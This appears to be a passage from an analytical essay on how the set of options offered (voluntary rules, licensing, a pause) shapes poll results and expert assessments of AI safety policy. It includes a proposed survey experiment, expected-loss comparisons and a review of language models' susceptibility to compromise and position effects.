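Other polls of this kind find even larger majorities. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 89% of American adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% supported a federal power to block a risky one. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that in a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause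 on advanced AI until it is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both (73 + 64 − 100). A campaigner for either policy can truthfully claim a majority, but these figures don't show which policy more people would choose if they had to pick one.

Researchers could still look for a menu effect with single items by asking half the sample about a ban first and the other half about a slowdown first. If the slowdown got higher ratings from people who had been asked about the ban first, that would be evidence of a contrast effect.

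### Two policies at a time

*UK Compass* used forced choices because they stop people from agreeing with everything. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran the study of 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025, with YouGov collecting the data. In one pair of options, 85% thought the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. In another, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, 10% would trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily, and 11% were unsure.

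These large majorities preferred binding rules to voluntary ones, but binding rules were the stricter option in both pairs. The results don't show what would happen to that lead if a pause were also available.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used pairs in a more elaborate way. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of invented proposals each, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Every proposal had three features, which the researchers varied at random:

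- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Its authors were either "government authorities" or "technology firms".
- It applied at either the "national level" or the "international level".

People said which proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal for safety than one for innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. This gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not choose between purposes. In the remaining 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 / 0.57), or roughly 60% to 40%.

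Lundgren and Tallberg showed proposals in pairs, so no proposal was the middle one, and features with only two versions had no middle version either. They could adapt their design by adding an intermediate level of strictness and sometimes showing three proposals at once. As in the agree-or-disagree surveys, respondents rated even proposals with the less popular features above the midpoint on average.

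The AI Policy Institute came closer to varying the menu, because it paired each of three policies with each of the others.

| Pair | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Mandatory standards are the middle policy of the three, but they won both of their pairwise comparisons, where only one other policy was shown. Spatial voting explains this if most voters' ideal policy is close to mandatory standards. Their description probably helped too, since it mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control.

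These pairs yield a prediction for a poll that offers all three policies. Under regularity, no answer can get a larger share in that poll than its lowest share in the pairs. That limits standards to 66%, the ban to 21%, no regulation to 8% and "not sure" to 13%. If the last three all reached their limits, standards would still get 58%. Regularity therefore allows standards between 58% and 66%, and a share above 66% would violate it. Given the sampling error in two polls of this size, the share would have to be about 72% to be convincing evidence of a violation.

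In the same survey, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was one with safety, security and job protections. The second alternative was better, so people had a good reason to answer differently, but the difference could easily be mistaken for a menu effect.

### Three petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that offered people a real choice with a middle option. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 about policies to promote technological change, restrain it or compensate people for its effects. The policies concerned jobs and automation, not catastrophic risk.

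The survey listed nine policies, including a tax on firms that use robots, stronger regulation of AI and social media, a universal income, and tax credits for innovation, and people could choose as many as they liked. That list has no middle option, because a universal income isn't a milder version of a robot tax or a stricter version of a tax credit.

The petitions were easier to put in order. One asked politicians to promote automation and AI, one asked them to protect workers from it, and a "balanced" one asked for both. Among the 3,304 people in the control group, 12% were willing to sign the optimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 17% the pessimistic one. At the end of the survey, everyone willing to sign got a link to their chosen petition on Change.org. Only about 3% of the full sample signed, but 52% of those signatures went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one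 and 12% to the optimistic one.

The balanced petition did much better when signing was public, which fits Simonson's idea that people choose what is easiest to defend. In a follow-up survey, people associated it more with political correctness, and less with anger and fear, than the other two petitions. But the few hundred people who signed may have differed from those who only said they would. The balanced petition also had "a balanced approach" in its title and promised the benefits of both alternatives. A licensing law, by contrast, offers less freedom than voluntary commitments and less caution than a pause.

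Battiston and colleagues offered everyone the same petitions but varied what people read beforehand: an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician, or nothing. Among people willing to sign something, the balanced petition's share rose by 3.9 percentage points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on that share. So reading an extreme view went with more support for the middle option only when the view was optimistic. About two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on people's policy preferences.

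The study suggests that AI policy is a good area in which to look for menu effects, which should be strongest among people without settled views. Only 24% of respondents picked the right answer from three choices when asked how systems such as ChatGPT work, fewer than the third expected from guessing.

### Three or more positions

Several recent polls have offered people a range of positions on AI development. In one, the Future of Life Institute asked people when, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said never and 34% said only once it was shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

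The second answer is close to the pause that 64% supported when asked about it on its own, yet only 34% chose it here. People who want developers never to build superhuman AI probably also support a pause when they aren't offered anything stricter. The figures fit this explanation, since 30% and 34% add up to 64%, although the separate question was about advanced AI in general. A pause may therefore have majority support while being the first choice of about a third of people.

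The middle answer did better for "expert-level" AI, where 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable and 17% said never. That difference reflects how people see the two technologies, but it can't show whether being in the middle helped, because everyone saw the same range of answers.

Offering a middle answer can change the headline result of a survey question about the speed of AI development. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly despite mistakes. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which reports a question with a middle answer, 63% said in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% said at about the right pace, and 16% were unsure.

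Two polls from 2023 allow a similar comparison, because only one offered a middle answer. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of people said the pace of AI was too fast, 30% said it was fine, and 2.5% said it was too slow. Another poll asked about slowing AI down or speeding it up, and 72% chose slowing while 8% chose speeding up. Among people who took a side, 95% gave the cautious answer in the first poll and 90% did in the second. The middle answer may have drawn a larger fraction of the people who would otherwise have wanted more speed than of those who would have wanted less. But this is only a hint, because the samples were different and one question was about the current pace while the other was about what to do.

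The middle answer in a survey is not always the most popular. Half of the voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, compared with 20% who would let states set their own rules indefinitely and 16% who would bar them from regulating it. That middle answer was also close to the existing situation, so some voters may have chosen it because it was familiar. But in a poll of 1,787 readers described in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, more people wanted to stop AI development now (46%) than to delay it until safeguards existed (30%). Those readers chose to take part, and people who want to stop AI may have been more likely to do so.

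### An experiment on voluntary rules, licensing and a pause

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding or removing an AI policy changes how people choose between the others. The closest evidence remains Simonovits's work on other political issues. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of three menus, with each policy described in exactly the same words wherever it appeared:

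- **No rules:** AI companies follow only the laws that apply to every business.
- **Voluntary:** AI companies write, publish and enforce their own safety rules.
- **Licensing:** AI companies need government permission to train or release their most capable systems.
- **Pause:** AI companies must stop developing more capable systems until independent experts agree that it is safe to continue.

| Menu | Middle policy | Licensing's standing against voluntary rules, if people avoid extremes |
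|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, licensing | None | Baseline |
| Voluntary, licensing, pause | Licensing | Rises |
| No rules, voluntary, licensing | Voluntary | Falls |

The policy descriptions should avoid words such as "balanced" and "moderate". The policies should appear in random order, so that the middle one isn't always in the middle of the page, and every menu should include a "not sure" option.

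People would first rank the policies. Their first choices give licensing's relative share. The full rankings are a better test because they also count people who switch to a pause but still prefer licensing to voluntary rules. The researchers should report both figures.

Next, people would rate how moderate or extreme licensing and voluntary rules seem, and estimate how much each would reduce the chance of a serious AI accident. Effectiveness needs its own question because people can want a law without trusting the government to make it work. In the *UK Compass* survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% must have wanted stronger laws despite that distrust.

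Comparing the answers would help explain any change in the rankings. If licensing gained support and seemed more moderate, but people thought it was no more effective than before, its middle position would be the likely reason. If people also thought it would prevent more accidents, they might have taken the pause as a sign that experts were worried and had thought hard about what would work.

The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 45% rank licensing above voluntary rules on the two-policy menu, and the pause raises that to 52%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

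n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.07² ≈ 795

or about 800 people, which makes 2,400 for the three menus. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The rest of the formula compares the natural variation in people's answers with the square of the 7-point difference.

Two practical details raise that number. Relative share counts only people whose first choice is licensing or voluntary rules, so if 20% pick the pause and 10% are unsure, the group that sees the pause needs about 1,150 people. Testing both of the larger menus against the baseline would take about 965 usable answers per group, because each test would use a stricter significance level to limit false alarms.

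Licensing might also start well above 45%. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review, so required review had 75% of the support for the two options. Detecting a rise from 75% to 82% would take only about 540 people per group, but an effect that large is less likely because fewer voters are left to win over. A pilot study could show whether the voluntary option needs a fuller description of its advantages.

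Adding a pause to the options would give the clearest evidence against the compromise effect if it left the rankings of licensing and voluntary rules unchanged, or moved them towards voluntary rules. If licensing gained as much from adding "no rules" as from adding a pause, that would also count against the effect, because "no rules" makes voluntary rules the middle option and should help them instead. An equal gain would suggest that a longer list makes people favour regulation more for some other reason.

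If the researchers found no difference, they could rule out a large effect but not a rise of 2 or 3 points, because with 800 people per group the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points either way. Detecting a rise of 3.5 points, half the size of the one in the example, would take about 3,200 people per group.

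## How to judge a policy independently of the options beside it

A policy's middle position can be a good reason to choose it only when the position is evidence of something else, such as what voters want or what experts believe. The argument to moderation is the fallacy of assuming that the truth, or the best policy, must lie between two opposing views. Suppose one engineer thinks a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and another thinks 10. A limit of 25 tonnes makes sense if both are modestly wrong in opposite directions. If one of them read the plans for a different bridge, 25 is either needlessly low or dangerously high.

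### When the middle is a good choice

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved the median-voter result, which explains why moderate bills often win. Suppose five legislators want strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 out of 10. The median legislator wants 3, and a bill at 3 beats any other bill in a head-to-head majority vote. The result requires that the bills lie on a single line, that every legislator likes a bill less the further it is from her ideal in either direction, and that everyone votes honestly. An odd number of voters rules out ties.

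The median depends on the voters' preferences, so the middle option on offer may not be the one the median voter prefers. If the available bills are at 3, 5 and 9, the bill at 5 is the middle option, but it loses to the bill at 3 by three votes to two. Even when the middle bill is also the median legislator's favourite, that shows only that it can win, since all five legislators may have misjudged the danger.

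A middle policy can also be a hedge. Suppose the right strictness is equally likely to be 2 or 8, and the harm from a mistake is the square of its size. A policy at 5 is off by 3 either way, for a harm of 9. A policy at 2 causes no harm if 2 is right and a harm of 36 if 8 is right, for an average of 18. But if nothing below 8 prevents a catastrophe, a policy at 5 may be a waste.

The third good reason is that a middle policy may hold a coalition together, as Karnofsky hoped scaling policies would. That would make the policy more likely to pass and to survive the next election.

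### Strictness and expected loss

Knowing how strict three policies are is not enough to rank them. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and each policy leaves some risk of one and has a cost of its own:

expected loss = risk × 100 + cost of the policy

The numbers in this table are made up.

| Case | Measure | Light | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the safety comes from the last step | Risk | 10% | 9% | 2% |
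| | Cost | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| | **Expected loss** | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Most of the safety comes from the first step | Risk | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| | Cost | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| | **Expected loss** | 10 | 6 | 11 |

The middle policy is the worst of the three in the upper case and the best in the lower case. In the upper case, moving from light to middle costs 5 units and prevents 1 unit of expected damage, while moving from middle to strict costs 1 more and prevents 7 more. In the lower case, the first move costs 2 and prevents 6, and the second costs 6 more and prevents 1 more. If each step towards strictness prevents less damage per unit of cost than the one before, the middle policy can't be the worst of the three. People who favour the middle may be assuming that returns diminish in this way without checking.

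Karnofsky's worry about a "partial pause" resembles the upper case. Such a pause might apply only in some countries, and researchers could move to others. It might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more chips, so progress would jump when the ban ended. Rules with many loopholes could also hold back careful developers while others raced ahead. Each version would have many of the drawbacks of a full pause but would add little safety.

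He thought an incomplete pause would probably be good if it took the form of an American law against training runs larger than the biggest at the time and the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on patchily enforced executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn. He was unsure about both judgments. Both policies lie between no pause and a global one, so being in the middle can't explain why he judged them differently. His reasons were mainly how long each would last and what other countries would conclude from it.

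### Criteria and scales

Assessors can guard against the influence of the other options by deciding what to measure before they read the proposals. They might measure how much each policy would reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe, how much product delays would cost, and how soon enforcement could start. A committee that picks its criteria after reading the proposals can easily pick the ones on which its favourite does well.

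The scales also need fixed ends. Analysts often score the worst option on the menu 0% and the best 100%, and this arithmetic alone can produce a compromise effect. In this invented example, safety has 40% of the weight and freedom to build has 60%.

| Policy | Safety (out of 10) | Freedom (out of 10) | Score without a pause | Score with a pause | Score on the fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
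| Voluntary framework | 3 | 8 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Licensing | 7 | 6 | 40 | 77 | 64 |
| Pause | 8 | 0 | – | 40 | 32 |

When licensing and the voluntary framework are the only options, licensing has the lower freedom score, so it gets 0% for freedom. Adding the pause moves licensing up to 75% of the new range and puts it ahead of the voluntary framework, even though licensing's own scores haven't changed and the pause comes last. On the fixed scale, licensing leads by 4 points with or without the pause.

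Assessors should also show the score for each dimension before adding them up. They can then discard any policy that is worse than another on every dimension, without agreeing on weights. The choice among the rest can depend on the weights. In the table, licensing scores highest on the fixed scale only if safety has more than a third of the weight. Separate scores also make double counting easier to spot. For example, "enforceability" and "risk reduction" overlap because a rule that nobody enforces reduces little risk.

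By late 2026, most experts choosing criteria would already know the main proposals. A new proposal may also reveal a consideration that everyone missed, such as whether a ban on data centres would move them abroad. The assessors should then add it as a criterion and rescore every policy.

### One at a time or in pairs

If each assessor sees only one policy, no other policy on the list can act as a decoy. But assessors still compare the policy with whatever they already have in mind. Polls that ask about policies one at a time also find majorities for almost all of them, so separate scores may be too close together to rank the policies.

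Research on AI systems suggests that judging options separately can reduce the influence of the other options but also make the judgments less accurate. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied a commercial model that sorts text into categories, such as the purpose of a bank customer's message. Adding a category to the list changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, even when the new category was off-topic and got almost no probability. The typical shift would turn an even split into one between 55–45 and 63–37. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category almost eliminated the problem, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. The size of that loss may not carry over to policy, which lacks the right answers that message sorting has.

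Comparing policies in pairs can reveal differences that separate scores miss. In a test described in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where a reference measure favoured one. When it compared those answers directly, it almost always chose a winner, with 78.5% accuracy. However, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two smaller models often chose winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, and often changed their verdicts when asked again. Assessors who compare policies in pairs should therefore repeat some comparisons and allow ties.

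Pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose a committee has three members with these rankings:

- **Ana:** voluntary framework, licensing, pause.
- **Ben:** licensing, pause, voluntary framework.
- **Cara:** pause, voluntary framework, licensing. She expects a licensing agency to entrench the largest companies.

The voluntary framework beats licensing by two votes to one, licensing beats the pause, and the pause beats the voluntary framework. Black's result doesn't apply because Cara prefers both ends of the line to the middle. Whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner. The pause wins if the committee first votes between the voluntary framework and licensing, but the voluntary framework wins if the committee first votes between licensing and the pause.

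*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI judges' preferences can also form cycles, so a ranking may depend on which answer the others are compared against. A committee that finds a cycle should compare every pair of policies, which takes three comparisons for three policies and 45 for ten. It should also report the cycle and look at the reasons behind it.

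### Changing the menu on purpose

Assessors can test whether their ranking depends on the other options by adding and removing options at both extremes. They might compare a voluntary framework with licensing, repeat the comparison with a pause on the list, then replace the pause with "no rules" and compare again. Giving different lists to different assessors works better, because people remember their earlier answers.

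An assessor may have a good reason to change her ranking. The pause proposal may have taught her about a danger she had overlooked, for example, and she should then be able to say what she learned. It is not a good reason that the proposal made licensing look moderate. A stable ranking doesn't prove much either, because a committee can make the same error with every set of options, and a committee of ten would probably miss a modest shift.

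With enough data, researchers can estimate how much people favour the middle option and correct for it. Beauchamp and colleagues did this with 550 people who chose between gambles and other amounts of money. One gamble offered a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, worth $55 on average. People compared it with seven sure amounts, listed from $57.00 down to $53.60, and showed where they would stop taking the sure money and prefer the gamble. The list had five versions, all with the same top and bottom amounts. The five amounts in between were evenly spaced in one version and bunched towards one end in the others. Someone who always switched near the middle row would therefore look keen on risk in one version and cautious in another.

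The researchers added a term for each row to a standard model of risky choice:

preference for the sure amount = (value of sure amount − value of gamble) / σ + c + random error

Here σ adjusts for the size of the sums, and c depends only on the row. People behaved as if c was positive in the top rows, close to zero in the middle and negative in the bottom rows, which moved their switching points towards the middle. At the top and bottom of the list, this effect was equal to 17% to 23% of the gamble's value.

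Without c in the model, the estimate of loss aversion ranged from 1.06 (almost none) to 1.75, depending on the version of the list. With c included, the estimates varied much less, and the estimate from all the data combined was 1.31. Recording which version each person saw would not have been enough, because every version has a middle row.

Only one of the four parts of the experiment used real money, although the main results held there too. The software also let people switch only once and filled in their remaining answers, which may have exaggerated their tendency to favor the middle. Beauchamp and colleagues warn that their estimates apply only to their set-up.

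To make a similar correction for policies, researchers would have to show each policy in several positions. This is easy for licensing, but a pause is in the middle only if the menu also includes something stricter, such as a permanent ban. The researchers would also have to make an assumption about the average effect of position, because every option on a menu has a position. Beauchamp and colleagues assumed that the position effects, c, added up to zero.

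### Language models as respondents and assessors

Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate survey respondents, and an official could ask one to rank several AI bills. In either case, the model's own sensitivity to which options are listed together could distort the result.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found compromise and attraction effects in several GPT models. The models were also sensitive to context when asked for suggestions or a list of pros and cons, which is closer to how an official would use them.

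Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a different result. They compared 501 people with their "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and the twins chose printers, televisions and phone plans from newly written menus. Adding an extreme option didn't significantly change how often people chose the middle option, but it made the twins choose the middle option less often. Only the people showed an attraction effect.

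The result for people is only weak evidence against the compromise effect, because the analysis measured how often people chose the middle option out of everything available, and earlier studies also found only a weak effect on that measure. People who took longer over their choices did show a compromise effect, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. The twins may simply have moved to the new option. The difference between the people and their twins is the main concern for anyone hoping to run a menu experiment on simulated voters. Across all 19 studies in the project, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20.

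Models can help predict the results of some experiments. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 could predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. But in the paper's own tests, the answer format could determine whether a model ranked countries in the correct order or in reverse.

Newer or larger models don't reliably avoid these problems. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, with varying stories about the purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive product when the story suggested a treat rather than a practical need. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the story, and step-by-step reasoning made two of the four models tested with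 it more sensitive. But *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that more thinking could reduce recent reasoning models' sensitivity to nudges such as default options. These studies changed the cues around a choice, not the set of options, so they are only indirect evidence about the compromise effect.

A model may also favour the middle for reasons unrelated to the policies:

- **Position on the page.** Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, had models choose among three paint colours for a child's room. With one group of mediocre colours, GPT-4o-mini always chose whichever was second on the list.
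- **Caution on rating scales.** *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that a Claude model and a Mistral model tended to give middle answers to survey questions.
- **Missing answers.** In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. They did so at least 48% of the time, and some always did. A forced choice would have hidden this.

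Wording also affects models' recommendations. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that describing the same odds as gains or losses changed the category of a model's recommendation in 32% of cases, though it rarely turned a yes into a no. One remedy is to state both the gain and the loss.

An official who uses a model to assess bills should therefore ask about each bill alone and about all of them together in every order, and should repeat each question several times. Yin and colleagues recommend repeating questions at a setting that makes the answers more varied, because a weak preference can look strong if the model always gives the same answer. The official should also ask for the estimates behind a ranking, because people can check those estimates.

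### A worked comparison

Suppose a committee wants to compare a voluntary framework, a licensing regime and a pause. Before reading the proposals, it decides to use expected loss, with a catastrophe again costing 100 units and a 10% risk of one if nobody adopts a policy. Separate teams then study one policy each and estimate how much of the risk it would prevent if it worked, how likely it is to work, and what it would cost:

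expected loss = 10 × (1 − share of risk prevented × chance of working) + cost

| Policy | Share of risk prevented | Chance of working | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Licensing | 60% | 80% | 2 | 7.2 |
| Pause | 90% | 50% | 4 | 9.5 |

These estimates are invented, but the teams would have to answer real questions. The voluntary framework has a low estimate because a company may not stop if its competitors continue. Licensing depends on a competent agency, and a pause depends on whether developers in other countries also stop.

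The committee then checks whether adding other options changes the ranking. "No rules" has an expected loss of 10. A permanent ban that costs 15 and has a 40% chance of preventing 95% of the risk has an expected loss of 21.2. Adding either one leaves the other scores unchanged, because each score uses only that policy's own estimates. For the same reason, pairwise comparisons based on these scores can't form a cycle.

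The estimates could still depend on which other options the estimators know about. Suppose a team assessing licensing has heard of the pause and puts the chance that licensing works at 90%, while a similar team that hasn't heard of it puts the chance at 80%. The expected loss is 6.6 by the first team's estimate and 7.2 by the second's. The committee should ask the first team what it knows about licensing that the second doesn't.

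It can then change one estimate at a time to see which ones determine the ranking.

| Change | Voluntary framework | Licensing | Pause | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | Licensing |
| Risk without a policy is 2% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | Voluntary framework |
| Voluntary framework has an 80% chance of working | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | Voluntary framework |
| Licensing has a 50% chance of working | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | Voluntary framework |
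| Pause has a 90% chance of working | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.9 | Pause |
| A failed pause raises the risk by a quarter | 8.5 | 7.2 | 10.8 | Licensing |

Any of the three policies can be the best, depending on the estimates. With the other estimates unchanged, the voluntary framework is best if the risk is below about 5.4%, and the pause is best if it has more than a 76% chance of working. In the last row, the pause is worse than having no policy, which was Karnofsky's concern about a partial pause.

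How likely the pause must be to work also depends on the risk without a policy. If that risk is 50%, the pause needs only about a 58% chance of working to beat licensing. So two people who agree on how likely the pause is to work can still disagree about whether it beats licensing, because one of them thinks AI is much more dangerous.

If half the experts put the risk at 2% and half at 18%, and the committee trusts both groups equally, it can use the average, 10%, because expected loss in this model rises in proportion to risk. Averaging the estimates is different from choosing a policy halfway between the ones each group prefers. The committee should also report the results for 2% and 18%, since the average hides the disagreement.

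Expected loss leaves out some things a committee may care about, such as who bears the cost, whether a law would survive in court, and how much power it would give the government. The committee could score these separately and say how much extra expected loss it would accept for better scores on them. The formula also treats each policy as either working or failing, but a real agency might catch some dangerous models and miss others. Knowing which estimates could reverse the ranking matters more than the precise scores, because the committee can then investigate those estimates first.

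### The menu in politics

Legislators choose among the bills in front of them, and a good policy that can't pass helps nobody. A committee can allow for this by estimating separately what a law would do and how likely it is to pass.

In the worked comparison, licensing reduces expected loss by 2.8 compared with no policy. If it has a 40% chance of passing, a campaign for it that has no other effects is worth 1.12 (40% × 2.8). Suppose that adding a pause to the debate raises that chance to 45%. The campaign is then worth 1.26, but the law is still worth 2.8 if it passes. A campaigner who also raised the 2.8 because licensing now looked moderate would be counting the same effect twice.

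The other options can also change what a law would achieve. A short pause might give a licensing agency time to hire staff, in which case the committee should assess the pause and licensing together. If rejecting a moderate bill would lead to a strict one passing, the moderate bill's supporters should compare it with the strict bill instead of with no policy.

Every assessment needs a point of comparison, and "no policy" is not an accurate baseline in the United States now that several states have laws on frontier AI. A better baseline is what would probably happen under the laws in force on a stated date. That baseline should change when a legislature passes a law, but not when someone only proposes one.
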